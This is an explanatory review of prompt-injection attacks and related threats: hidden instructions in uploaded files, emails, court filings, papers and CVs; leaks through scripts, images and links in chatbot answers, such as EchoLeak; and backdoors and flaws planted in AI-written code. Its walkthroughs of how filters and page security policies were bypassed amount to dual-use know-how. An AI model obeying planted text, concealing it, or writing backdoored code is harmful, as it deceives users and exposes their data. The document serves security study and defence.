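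Neither assistant followed the strange requests. Both solved the sixth problem, even though they noted that it wasn't on the printed page. Codex said it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but still answered the extra question. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the test can't give a failure rate. It does show that hidden text can change a model's task even when the model rejects obvious commands. An extra quadratic equation does little harm, but a hidden clause in a contract could enter a summary in the same way.

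Greshake and colleagues had warned about this kind of harm, describing models as a "vulnerable, easy-to-manipulate, intermediate layer between users and information". An attacker could use that position to falsify a summary, hide particular sources or insert an undisclosed advertisement. In their tests, the model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the planted claim, which would make a false answer look better researched. They expected the risk to be greatest when the reader can't easily check the original, as with a long document or one in a foreign language. Their individual examples showed that such attacks were possible, but didn't measure how often they would work.

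### Instructions in uploaded documents

In August 2025, Lian, Wang and colleagues compared seven commercial services in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*. They put one sentence, labelled as a system instruction, in the middle of an ordinary Word document, then uploaded the document through each service's normal website and asked for a summary or something similar. The sentence was in plain text with no formatting tricks. A person who read the whole document would have found it, but people often ask for a summary because they don't intend to read everything.

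The team tried four kinds of instruction. They told the model to claim that it couldn't process the file, to reply with an unrelated sentence, to send the user to an outside website instead of summarising, or to call the document outdated and mostly useless, however good it seemed.

The attack succeeded in 15 of the 28 combinations of service and instruction. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions, while ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the instructions to send the user to the outside website and to disparage the document, but not the other two.

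The instruction to disparage the document worked on five of the seven services, more than any other instruction, and was the only one that worked on Perplexity. It is also the hardest for a user to notice. A user who asks for a summary and gets a sentence about the weather knows that something has gone wrong, but one who gets a dismissive summary may just put the document aside.

These results are rough. The researchers recorded only whether each attack succeeded or failed, and Kimi gave different answers when they repeated the same test. They tried only one wording of each kind of instruction, so a service that resisted one sentence might have followed another. The models are also more than a year old. Still, services on sale at the same time differed widely, which suggests that the weakness depends partly on how a developer trains the model and assembles its input.

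### False warnings and false figures in email summaries

Email suits this attack because anyone can send a message to a stranger. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the best-known case, which came through 0DIN. A researcher hid an instruction in an email by making the text white or setting the font size to zero, and labelled it to look as if it came from an administrator. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Google's assistant Gemini ended its summary with a false warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, and gave a phone number to call.

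The message needed no link or attachment, which spam filters often look for. More importantly, the warning appeared in Google's own summary panel, where a user might reasonably expect a genuine security notice. 0DIN rated the social impact moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but still needed each victim to request a summary and act on it.

The attack worked in the demonstration, though Figueroa doesn't say how many attempts it took. Google replied that it was strengthening its defences. TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports that Google had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in real attacks. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already introduced protections, so this version got past at least some of them. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026)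 reports that the security company Permiso produced similar false alerts in Microsoft Copilot's summaries.

A wrong number in an otherwise sensible summary gives the reader less reason for suspicion than a fake warning, which asks them to do something unusual. Gibney describes a laboratory test of this by the security company Forcepoint in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Gibney built a simple summariser for Microsoft Outlook and sent it two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked almost identical on screen, but one contained hidden text with a different amount and date. The hidden text described itself as the authoritative record and the visible message as an old draft, and it instructed the model not to mention either point.

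The recipient could see 537 characters of the altered email, while the model received 1,009. Gibney set the success criteria in advance and tested the clean and altered versions ten times each. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None mentioned the real deadline or suggested that the email contained conflicting information. All ten summaries of the clean email were correct on the points that Gibney checked.

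The ten successes in ten runs are closer to a single result than to a 100% success rate, because Gibney set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to vary its wording as little as possible, which made the runs nearly identical. Gibney also tested only one email. The summariser had no protection, and its standing instructions only told the model to summarise whatever the user provided. Gibney acknowledges these limits and describes the set-up as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test shows how completely a hidden passage can replace the visible facts, but not how often this would happen in a commercial product.

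### Hidden text in court filings

Courts and law firms have started using AI to summarise documents, and each side in a lawsuit has a reason to influence what the other side and the judge read. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals court judge, asked whether litigants would try to give invisible instructions to a court's software. Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary.

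In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, a Connecticut litigant representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion with tiny white text under the heading and at the end. The text told any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to work towards reversing a court clerk's earlier decision against him. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) describes how Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper.

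The instruction had no effect on any ruling, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott responded by hiding more text, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video and a message in which he hoped nobody could see it. At the hearing he said he had been auditing the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke.

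Elliott defended the audit in an email to the news site 404 Media. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that he saw only two possible outcomes, which were that no AI read the instruction and nobody would ever discover it, or that an AI read it and the audit had succeeded. This leaves out the defendant's lawyers, who also receive every filing and might use AI to summarise it. Spader's decision covered them too, since the judge found that it was wrong to try to mislead whatever tool any reader might use, according to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026).

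On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and required him to bring all future filings to the courthouse on paper. The lawsuit could continue. Spader had to rely on the court's general authority over its own proceedings, because Connecticut's rule on AI doesn't cover planting text for another person's AI to read. That rule, adopted in June 2026 in response to invented citations, requires people to check what an AI tool produces before they file it.

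A Brazilian labour court had dealt with a similar attempt in May. Two lawyers had hidden white text in a petition, instructing the AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged (Ward, 2026, *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*). The court treated this as an attempt to manipulate its own systems, but the instruction might have worked just as well on software used by the opposing lawyers, since contesting a petition is normally the defendant's job.

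Unlike Connecticut's courts, Brazil's labour courts run AI on filings. Lee and Wood (2026) report in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* that the courts' system, Galileu, detected the hidden text and kept it from reaching the model. The two lawyers had to pay a tenth of the sum at stake, about $16,000, and the court also reported them to the bar.

Neither attempt changed an answer, and neither shows how a model would have responded if the text had reached it. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that when some lawyers ran their own tests, some models quickly flagged the hidden text but others didn't. Court cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is, since they include only the people who got caught. Elliott left gaps that a careful reader could see on a printed page, but a more skilful attacker might leave none.

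### Papers under review

Academic journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot, often against the rules. In July 2025 the news organisation Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers for AI to give only positive reviews. Some commentators called this self-defence against lazy reviewers, but the hidden instructions also gave these researchers an advantage over everyone who had submitted an honest paper.

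It is hard to tell whether the simplest hidden instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test with two papers rejected by ICLR, a leading conference. The researchers added a hidden request for a positive review with no negatives, then asked GPT-4o for a review five times. The model still listed negatives, and it gave high ratings with or without the hidden request.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same problem on a larger scale, using 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Very simple hidden instructions produced acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time even without them. For those models, a hidden instruction could add at most five percentage points, so an author who used one would take a serious risk for very little gain, at least if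 the reviewer simply copied the model's recommendation.

More elaborate instructions seem to have larger effects. The paper *ChatGPT* (2025) summarises an experiment with 26 rejected papers and four commercial models, in which carefully written hidden text reliably changed the tone of a review or prevented the model from producing a proper one. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that such text can raise a review score from 5.34 to 7.99. These findings are compatible with Keuper's, because a model that accepts nearly everything can still raise its scores. A score could matter more than the recommendation when a conference has to choose among papers.

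Conferences responded with penalties. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, lists prompt injection in its 2026 rules among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections". In a desk rejection, the organisers turn a paper down without completing its review.

ICML's organisers also put hidden prompts into every submitted paper to identify reviewers who used AI when they weren't supposed to, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The essay *AI's latest casualty* counts 506 reviewers caught this way, including 51 who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. Many of the reviewers had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of them, about 2% of all submissions (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026).

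Hundreds of reviewers, using whatever AI tools they preferred, submitted text that a hidden instruction had altered, and apparently didn't notice. This is better evidence than most laboratory tests that hidden text can affect real work, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI without getting caught. It is also easier to make a model leave a detectable mark than to make it praise a bad paper. Some scientists objected to catching reviewers this way. One told The Transmitter that it was a "poor mechanism" that put too much blame on reviewers and didn't address the larger problems of peer review.

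### CVs

Job applicants have used the same trick, adding white text to their CVs with instructions for screening software to rate them highly. Ward cites an account of this from August 2023, and *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes it as one of the first uses of the technique after the demonstrations on Bing. Most of the evidence is reports that people tried it, and measurements of whether it got anyone an interview are much harder to find.

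An applicant may not know either. Employers rarely explain why they chose to interview someone, and they may use software that only searches for keywords and can't follow instructions. If a recruiter notices the white text, the applicant may hear nothing back. In *AI Prompt Injections* (July 2026), the law firm Mintz used the Brazilian court case to warn US employers about hidden instructions in the documents they receive. When the trick works on a hiring system, the employer gets a misleading ranking, and a better applicant may lose an interview without learning why.

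## How can a model's answer attack the browser that displays it?

In the cases so far, a manipulated answer did harm because somebody believed it. An answer can also do harm through the browser that displays it, before anyone reads it. In the last step of 0DIN's example, a web page runs code that a poisoned model wrote. The attacker doesn't have to poison the training data, though. Every documented case below began with text in the model's input, such as an uploaded file or an email.

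### From answer to web page

Because a model can only produce text, most chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that uses asterisks for bold text and brackets for links and images. Software in the chat page converts the Markdown into HTML and adds it to the page, usually while the rest of the answer is still arriving. Markdown can also contain raw HTML, which the software can delete, display as plain characters or pass to the browser unchanged. Some applications deliberately run HTML that the model has written so that, for example, a user who asks for a small game can play it immediately.

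The browser handles HTML written by the model in the same way as HTML written by the site's developers, because it has no record of who wrote which part of the page. A script on one site normally can't read what another site has stored, but within its own site it has much the same access as the user. It can read the conversation and send messages in the user's name. Often it can also copy the session token, a string of characters that shows the server that the user has logged in. Someone who has the token can usually get into the account without a password.

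The table sets out what each kind of attack requires.

| What the answer contains | The model must | The application must | The browser must |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script | Write the code out intact | Put the answer into the page as live HTML | Run the script, with no rule on the page that forbids it |
| An image whose address contains private text | Have the private text in its input and copy it into the address | Display images from addresses that the model wrote | Request the image from the attacker's server, or from a permitted service that passes the request on |
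| A deceptive link | Write the link and a believable reason to follow it | Make the link clickable without checking where it leads | Open the destination when the user clicks |

### Scripts in the answer

An application can stop a script in a model's answer from running by encoding the answer, which means replacing the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that only display them. The reader then sees the script as text. Without this step, the page is open to cross-site scripting (XSS).

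*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes three forms of XSS that can pass through a model. In reflected XSS, the script comes back in the reply to the request that caused it. In stored XSS, the application saves the script, perhaps in a support ticket or a chat history, and later displays it to someone else. In DOM-based XSS, the page's own script inserts the model's answer unsafely. These forms overlap in chat applications because most chat pages use their own script to insert every answer. For victims, the main difference is that a stored script can reach people who have never used the chatbot.

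Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's example of reflected XSS is a flaw that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in DeepSeek's chatbot in late 2024. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how Rehberger, without typing any code himself, asked the chatbot to list the standard pieces of code that testers use to check for XSS. The chatbot wrote the list, and the page ran one of the items.

So far Rehberger had only attacked his own account. To show how an outsider could use the flaw, he created a text file containing an encoded script and an instruction to decode it and write out the result without any formatting. He then uploaded the file for the chatbot to analyse. The encoding helped because filters often block recognisable scripts, and this one became recognisable only when the model wrote it out. DeepSeek's page kept the session token where any script on the page could read it. Rehberger's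 script displayed the token on the screen, but a real attacker would have sent it to another server.

A victim would have had to upload the attacker's file, which is a normal thing to do when you want a stranger's document summarised. Rehberger reported the flaw through the app's contact form, and after a short exchange DeepSeek fixed it within a day.

Where a script runs also matters, as a later report about DeepSeek shows. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that several DeepSeek versions allow XSS and rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. But the scripts run at a separate web address, which seems to exist for previewing HTML, and the entry notes that some people consider this intended behaviour. A browser wouldn't normally let a script at that address read a token stored by the main chat site. If the two sites are separate, a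 script that could have taken over an account in 2024 may now be able to do little more than display a web page.

### From a shared conversation to an administrator's account

In 2026, the security company Quarkslab described how its testers took over a customer's live system with the customer's permission. To protect the customer's identity, the company demonstrated the attack on a replica, an invented medical assistant called FailMed AI.

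The testers started with an ordinary user's account. They asked the assistant about their health and told it to end its answer with a piece of script, and the page ran that script. The session token was in a cookie, a small item of data that the browser sends to the site with each request. A single setting can hide a cookie from scripts, but the developers hadn't turned it on, so the script could read the token.

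At this point the testers could only steal their own token. They then noticed that every saved conversation had a predictable web address and that the server never checked who was opening it, so they could send another user a link to their own conversation. If that user was logged in and opened the link, the saved answer ran the script and sent the user's token to the testers. If an administrator opened it, the testers gained control of the whole platform.

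This was stored XSS because the script sat in a saved conversation until the victim opened it. The attack began as a direct prompt attack, since the testers typed the instruction themselves. The missing ownership check let it reach the chatbot's other users.

The replica used a customised model because the original was no longer available. It accurately shows how the web flaws combined, but reveals little about how readily a current model would write the script. Quarkslab's main recommendation was to treat the model as untrusted and encode all its output. Quarkslab doesn't report when the customer fixed the flaws.

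### Does the model create the flaw or only reach it?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the underlying flaw is usually in a part of the application that already accepts input without checking it, and that the model carries the attacker's text there. They trace this pattern through eight kinds of web flaw, including forged requests that write to an assistant's memory. The DeepSeek and Quarkslab customer cases both fit the pattern, since encoding the answers would have made the scripts harmless whatever the model wrote.

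*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, similarly concludes that models act as intermediaries that spread and amplify older web vulnerabilities. It matches OWASP's "improper output handling" to entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. One entry covers the failure to encode output properly, a mistake programmers were making long before chatbots existed.

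A model can still make an old flaw much easier to reach. A shop may encode every customer review but display its chatbot's summary of those reviews as live HTML, because its developers think of the chatbot as their own software. An attacker whose script won't run on the review page could then try to get it to run through the summary. OWASP compares the risk to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because their input can control what the model writes.

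The choice of model also affects whether an attack works. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert website whose assistant could fetch web addresses, and tried to make the assistant fetch private pages that only the site's server could reach. They tested these server requests and left XSS to future work. They tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each.

With the same application, Llama 3.3 complied in all 40 trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Adding a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, with an order to refuse all others, stopped every direct attack. But when the researchers planted the instruction in a concert review, the stricter prompt raised Llama's failures from six in ten to ten in ten, while it cut GPT-oss's from five in ten to none.

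The ten trials for each attack ran in a single conversation, so earlier replies may have influenced later ones, and the exact rates are unreliable. The differences between models are still too large to ignore. A cautious model may refuse to output an attack that the application would have let through, but a developer who relies on such refusals could lose this protection by switching to a cheaper model.

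### Images that carry private text

An image can leak information without running any script. When a page contains an image, the browser automatically requests it from the address given. That address can include extra text, which the server that receives the request can record.

Suppose the kettle seller uses the hidden passage to tell the shop's chatbot to end its answer with a small picture from the seller's own server, and to put the customer's delivery address at the end of the picture's URL. If the chatbot has the delivery address and follows the instruction, the customer's browser sends that address to the seller as soon as it tries to display the picture. The customer may see a broken image icon, or nothing if the picture is a single transparent dot.

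The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can add text to what it reads by emailing an employee. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs used a single email to extract private data.

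First, Copilot had to retrieve the email. The researchers made it very long, divided it into sections that claimed to be guides to office matters such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the same instructions in each section. Retrieval software often splits long documents into pieces, so a question about any of these subjects might bring up one of the sections.

The email also had to get past a filter for instructions aimed at Copilot, so the researchers wrote it as if to the employee and never mentioned AI. They included instructions to find the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address. They also wrote not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so that Copilot's answer wouldn't reveal where the instructions had come from.

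Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but not links written in a less common Markdown notation. The researchers' first version of the attack used such a link, which leaked the data if the employee clicked it. The same notation worked for images, which the browser loads without a click.

The researchers still had to get around the content security policy on Copilot's page, a list of places from which the browser may load material. Their server wasn't on the list, so they searched the permitted Microsoft addresses for a service that would fetch another address on request. One in SharePoint worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but one in Teams needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the private text on to the researchers' server.

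According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the final version didn't need the employee to click anything in the email or the answer. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Someone who uses Copilot all day may eventually ask one. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but doesn't say how often.

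Stealing data through a link or an image was an established method before EchoLeak. Willison (2025), in a short post with the same title as Ravia's, describes EchoLeak as a variant of a leak already seen in "a dozen different products". Reddy and Gujral's claim that people had considered such attacks largely theoretical until then therefore seems overstated. EchoLeak's main advance was to get through several layers of protection in a major product with so little help from the victim.

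### The same product, a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another way to leak data through an image, found in June 2026 in the version of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's data. The search page accepted a question as part of its web address, and Copilot followed any instructions in that question. An attacker could send an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft page with the instructions already in it. One click made Copilot search the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because some services include login codes in them.

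Microsoft defended against dangerous HTML in answers by marking it as code, so that the browser would display it instead of acting on it. But Microsoft did this only when the answer was complete, and the browser requested the image while the answer was still arriving. The request went through Bing's image search, a permitted service that fetches pictures from any address, much as Teams had done for EchoLeak.

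According to The Next Web, Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Varonis published the details on 15 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Unlike EchoLeak's final version, this attack required the victim to click a link. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so an employee who checked the address might still have trusted it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's argument applies less well to image leaks than to scripts. Both attacks on Copilot relied on ordinary web flaws, including a faulty filter and permitted services that would contact any server. But an application may have good reasons to show images, and the browser loaded them as it normally would. Ravia places the central fault in the assistant, because an email from outside the company should never have been able to direct Copilot to the company's private information. Repairing the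 page would block this route for leaking data, but the model would still follow the email's instructions.

### How readily does a model write the leak?

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, measured the model's part in these attacks. The team, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, tested an NVIDIA research assistant that writes reports from uploaded documents and web searches. In one scenario with a made-up user, planted text told the assistant to include an image and a link whose URLs contained the user's email address and ID number.

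A report scored 1 if it contained the image and link with the user's details filled in, and 0.5 if they appeared without the details. The half score makes sense because even an image without the details can reveal to an outside server that someone has opened the report. But it makes averages hard to interpret, since 0.5 could mean that the assistant leaked the details half the time, or that it always included the image and link but never the details.

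The researchers ran each scenario 105 times. Across all the scenarios with planted text, including some unrelated to links, the average score fell from 0.38 in the assistant's first summary to 0.17 in the final report. Some of the planted material dropped out as the assistant revised its text in several stages.

The team then told the assistant not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic, and tested this instruction on a few scenarios where the attacks had worked particularly well, including the image leak. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack in every scenario still scored 1, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can plant many pages.

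In another scenario, the researchers tried to make the assistant write a browser script in a financial report, and at least one attempt succeeded. This provides a little of the evidence missing from the TicketOracle experiment, because it shows that planted text can make a working product write a script into its answer.

These scores probably overstate the danger to a user. The researchers inserted the planted text directly into the search results, so the assistant didn't have to find it. They also scored the text of the report, not what a browser did with it. A real leak would need an application that displayed the image and a policy that allowed it. The scoring also has some error, because another model, GPT-4.1, did much of it. In a sample of 99 reports, GPT-4.1 gave the same score as a human 77% of the time and rarely differed by more than half a point.

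### Links with the assistant's authority

A deceptive link needs less from the software than the other attacks do, but it works only if the user clicks it. A link's text is separate from its destination, so a link that appears to lead to a bank can lead anywhere. Many people have learned to be wary of links in email, but they may be less careful with one from an assistant they chose to consult, especially if it answers the question they just asked.

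Lian and colleagues' uploaded documents, described earlier, made several commercial chatbots send users to an outside website. Ghosh and colleagues tested links disguised as references in a research report. Such links are hard to spot because readers expect a list of references to contain unfamiliar addresses and seldom open them all. A link can also carry private text in its address, as in the first version of EchoLeak. Clicking that link leaks the text and takes the user to the attacker's site.

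The application makes a link clickable, as its developers intended, and the browser opens it when the user asks, so the argument that a model only carries an attack to an existing web flaw hardly applies here. Singh and colleagues include content manipulation and social engineering among their categories of web threat, but find no matching entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses. They explain that the problem comes from what models generate, not from a conventional programming mistake.

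OWASP separates improper output handling from overreliance, which concerns people trusting answers too much. A deceptive link involves both. The application could check the link's destination or show the full address, but it can't easily detect a false reason for recommending the link. The false Gmail warning described earlier avoided link checks by giving a phone number instead.

### How many chat applications are vulnerable?

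No one seems to have published a count of chat applications that display answers unsafely. The known cases can't show how common the problem is, because researchers tend to publish the flaws they find and not the products that passed. Companies that pay for private tests also have little reason to publicise the results.

The closest field measurement is *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of 17 plug-ins that let website owners add a chatbot without building one. The researchers found the plug-ins on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024, and on 17,474 the following April. When they visited 200 of these sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered questions.

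Eight of the plug-ins, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without verifying it. A visitor could invent earlier messages, including ones that appeared to come from the site's owner. This made attempts to make the chatbot do unintended things, such as write code, three to eight times more effective. On its own, this mainly lets visitors misuse a chatbot in their own browser. It would endanger others if the site saved the conversation and a staff member later opened it on a page that didn't encode the text, as happened with Quarkslab's customer.

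The other main finding, closer to the kettle example, is that fifteen of the plug-ins could copy text from a website for the chatbot to use but didn't distinguish the owner's text from strangers' reviews and comments. In a random sample of online shops, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to such outside text. If one of these shops also displayed answers without encoding them, a single review could run a script in the browser of anyone who asked about the product.

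Kaya and colleagues' figures measure only the first of those two conditions, so the share of shops that meet both could be anywhere from almost none to the full 13%. Some of the weaknesses may be gone, since the researchers warned the plug-in makers and the most widely used plug-in received critical fixes. Many of the other plug-ins were still vulnerable when the study appeared.

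## How do hidden flaws get into code that a model writes?

A script in a chatbot's answer harms the person reading it, but code that a programmer asked for can harm many people who never see the conversation, because they use the product the programmer builds with it.

Suppose the kettle shop's developer asks a model to write a page for searching customer reviews. Safe code keeps the visitor's search words separate from the database command. If the code instead pastes those words into the command, a visitor who types part of a command can make the database return something else, such as every customer's address. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. The page still works normally, but customers can have their data stolen.

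Models also write such flaws when nobody is attacking them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an early test in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote insecure code in about 40% of scenarios. A planted flaw may look exactly like one of these mistakes, but the attacker knows what to look for, can choose one that is easy to exploit, and may be able to get it into many products.

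An attacker can poison the code a model learns from, tamper with what passes between the developer and the model, or wait for the model to recommend software that doesn't exist and then publish software under that name.

### Poisoned training code

Models learn to program largely from public repositories, collections of project files that anyone can post on sites such as GitHub. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster and colleagues pioneered attacks through this code by poisoning autocompleters, early models that suggest the next piece of a program as someone types.

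The attacks targeted the points where a programmer has to choose a security setting, such as an encryption mode. One mode, ECB, is insecure because it turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, which leaves patterns in the original visible. After poisoning, the probability that a model gave to the insecure option rose from 0% to 100% in every project. A targeted version of the attack had this effect only in one chosen project. In other projects, the model became less likely than before to suggest the insecure option, so testing it there would have made it look safer.

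Developers can scan training code for known flaws and delete what they find. CodeBreaker, the attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), evades these scans by having a language model rewrite the insecure code until detection tools no longer flag it.

Later studies attacked models that write whole programs on request. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2024), 81 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, were enough to plant a backdoor. It worked on the first try 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The number of examples fits Souly and colleagues' finding that 50 to 90 could plant a simple backdoor through fine-tuning.

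*FloatDoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that an outside auditor would probably miss, because it is triggered by the type of computing platform the model runs on. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on pairs of safe and vulnerable programs that Hubinger and colleagues had used for their backdoors, then tested it on independently written programming tasks. With only the mechanism for recognising the platform, the model wrote vulnerable code 11.8% of the time. The full backdoor raised that rate by 37 percentage points on the target platform, to about 49%, but by only 4 points on the auditor's platform.

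The tasks were new to the model, so this result suggests that a backdoored model can fit flaws to programs it hasn't seen. Hu and colleagues couldn't show this with a fixed command. But the attacker has to control the fine-tuning and then persuade people to use the altered model, so posting bad code on GitHub wouldn't be enough.

### Tampering between the developer and the model

Other attacks work without changing the model. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, assumed a criminal who has either broken into a developer's ChatGPT account or got a malicious extension into the developer's browser, but has no access to the training data, the weights or the provider's servers. Criminals already trade in stolen passwords, and malicious extensions have reached millions of people through official stores. The attack also requires the developer to copy code from ChatGPT's website without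 checking it closely.

An attacker with access to a user's ChatGPT account can edit Custom Instructions, a setting whose text ChatGPT adds to every request. In June 2025, Ryu and colleagues found that nobody received an alert when this text changed, even if the change came from another continent. The text needed to plant a flaw depended on how ChatGPT handled that kind of flaw.

| What ChatGPT did | What the attacker had to add | Example |
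|---|---|---|
| Wrote the flaw without any attack | Nothing | A web form that accepts dangerous files |
| Obeyed a plain request for the flaw | A sentence describing the weak version | Encryption keys that are too short |
| Ignored a plain request | A faulty safety check for ChatGPT to use | SQL injection |
| Wrote the flaw but warned about it | An order not to mention it, or a false name for it | Passwords written into the program |

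The faulty safety check is the cleverest of these because it makes the code look protected. The false name is less convincing. When the researchers told ChatGPT to call SQL injection something else, its output included a warning about a "banana overload vulnerability", a name strange enough that it might well have made a developer curious.

The extension sends a copy of each request to the attacker's server, where a small model, Llama 3.2, writes a flawed version of the code. The page still shows ChatGPT's real answer, but the "copy code" button copies the flawed version. Users can't find the flaw by reading the answer on the screen, and a more cautious ChatGPT wouldn't prevent the attack. If either model's answer contains several pieces of code in the same language, the extension can't match the two models' code, so the button copies the genuine code.

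Ryu and colleagues tested 13 classes of weakness, running each request three times with the malicious instruction and three times without. They report what kind of instruction each class needed but not how many attempts succeeded, so the results show that an attacker could obtain the flaws but not how reliably. ChatGPT also wrote at least three of these kinds of flaw in response to innocent requests, so the figure of 13 overstates what the attack added. The tests used GPT-4o in January 2025, and current models may behave differently.

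An earlier attack suggests that other models shared GPT-4o's weakness. Promptfoo's *Malicious Prompt Injection Attack* (2024) lists seven models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that wrote working but vulnerable code when an attacker added fewer than 500 bytes of text to the prompt.

### The EviLLM user study

Ryu and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers, mostly graduate students, to use ChatGPT for two programming tasks, storing website comments in a database and encrypting and decrypting text. Seven of the eight who worked with altered Custom Instructions submitted code containing both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 who worked with the malicious extension.

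With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to almost 100% for seven out of eight, and from about 46% to 95% for ten out of 13. A large share of similar people would probably submit the flaws, but the results don't show whether that share is about half or nearly all, or which attack works better.

None of the four people who submitted clean code had recognised an attack. One typed the code by hand and so never used the hijacked copy button. Another noticed something odd when pasting, but assumed a previous participant had left it on the clipboard. The researchers attributed the other two cases to shortcomings in the attack.

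An earlier version of the extension did much worse in a pilot with 22 people. Only two submitted both flaws, and three submitted one. The researchers blamed most of the failures on the extension, improved it, and left the pilot out of their main results. That was reasonable for judging the improved version, but it also excluded four people who had resisted the attack through their own efforts. One of them compared the pasted code with the code on the screen and found that they didn't match.

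The study had no group using an unaltered ChatGPT, so it can't show how many people would have submitted insecure code anyway. In one task from Oh and colleagues' earlier experiment with poisoned coding tools, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), eight developers using a poisoned autocompleter wrote vulnerable code, but five of the eight flaws weren't the planted one. The missing comparison is probably a smaller problem for Ryu and colleagues' database task, since ChatGPT normally avoided SQL injection even when the attacker asked for it directly.

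Participants who had considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws. But this was the only clear association among the nine factors the researchers examined, and with 21 people it could easily be due to chance.

### Couldn't the attacker do something worse?

Planting a flaw and waiting for it to reach a finished product may seem roundabout for someone who controls a developer's browser or account. That person could often do more direct harm, such as stealing private conversations or passwords. Ryu and colleagues accept a similar argument when they exclude attackers who can edit files on the developer's computer, because that threat existed before AI wrote code.

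They point out that a planted flaw can harm everyone who uses the resulting software, though they don't answer the objection directly. SQL injection in the kettle shop's website could expose all its customers, even though the attacker only broke into one developer's account. Even after the developer changes a password or removes an extension, the flawed code stays in the product, and in anything else that reuses it, until someone finds and fixes it. Fixing it may be harder if the model was designing a chip because, as *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) notes, hardware flaws are difficult to patch.

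This answer is most convincing when the attacker's access is worth little by itself but the software has many users. A ChatGPT account may contain nothing valuable, and the study's extension needed only the clipboard, the ChatGPT page and a connection to an outside server. An attacker with full control of the browser might instead use the developer's login to change the company's code directly.

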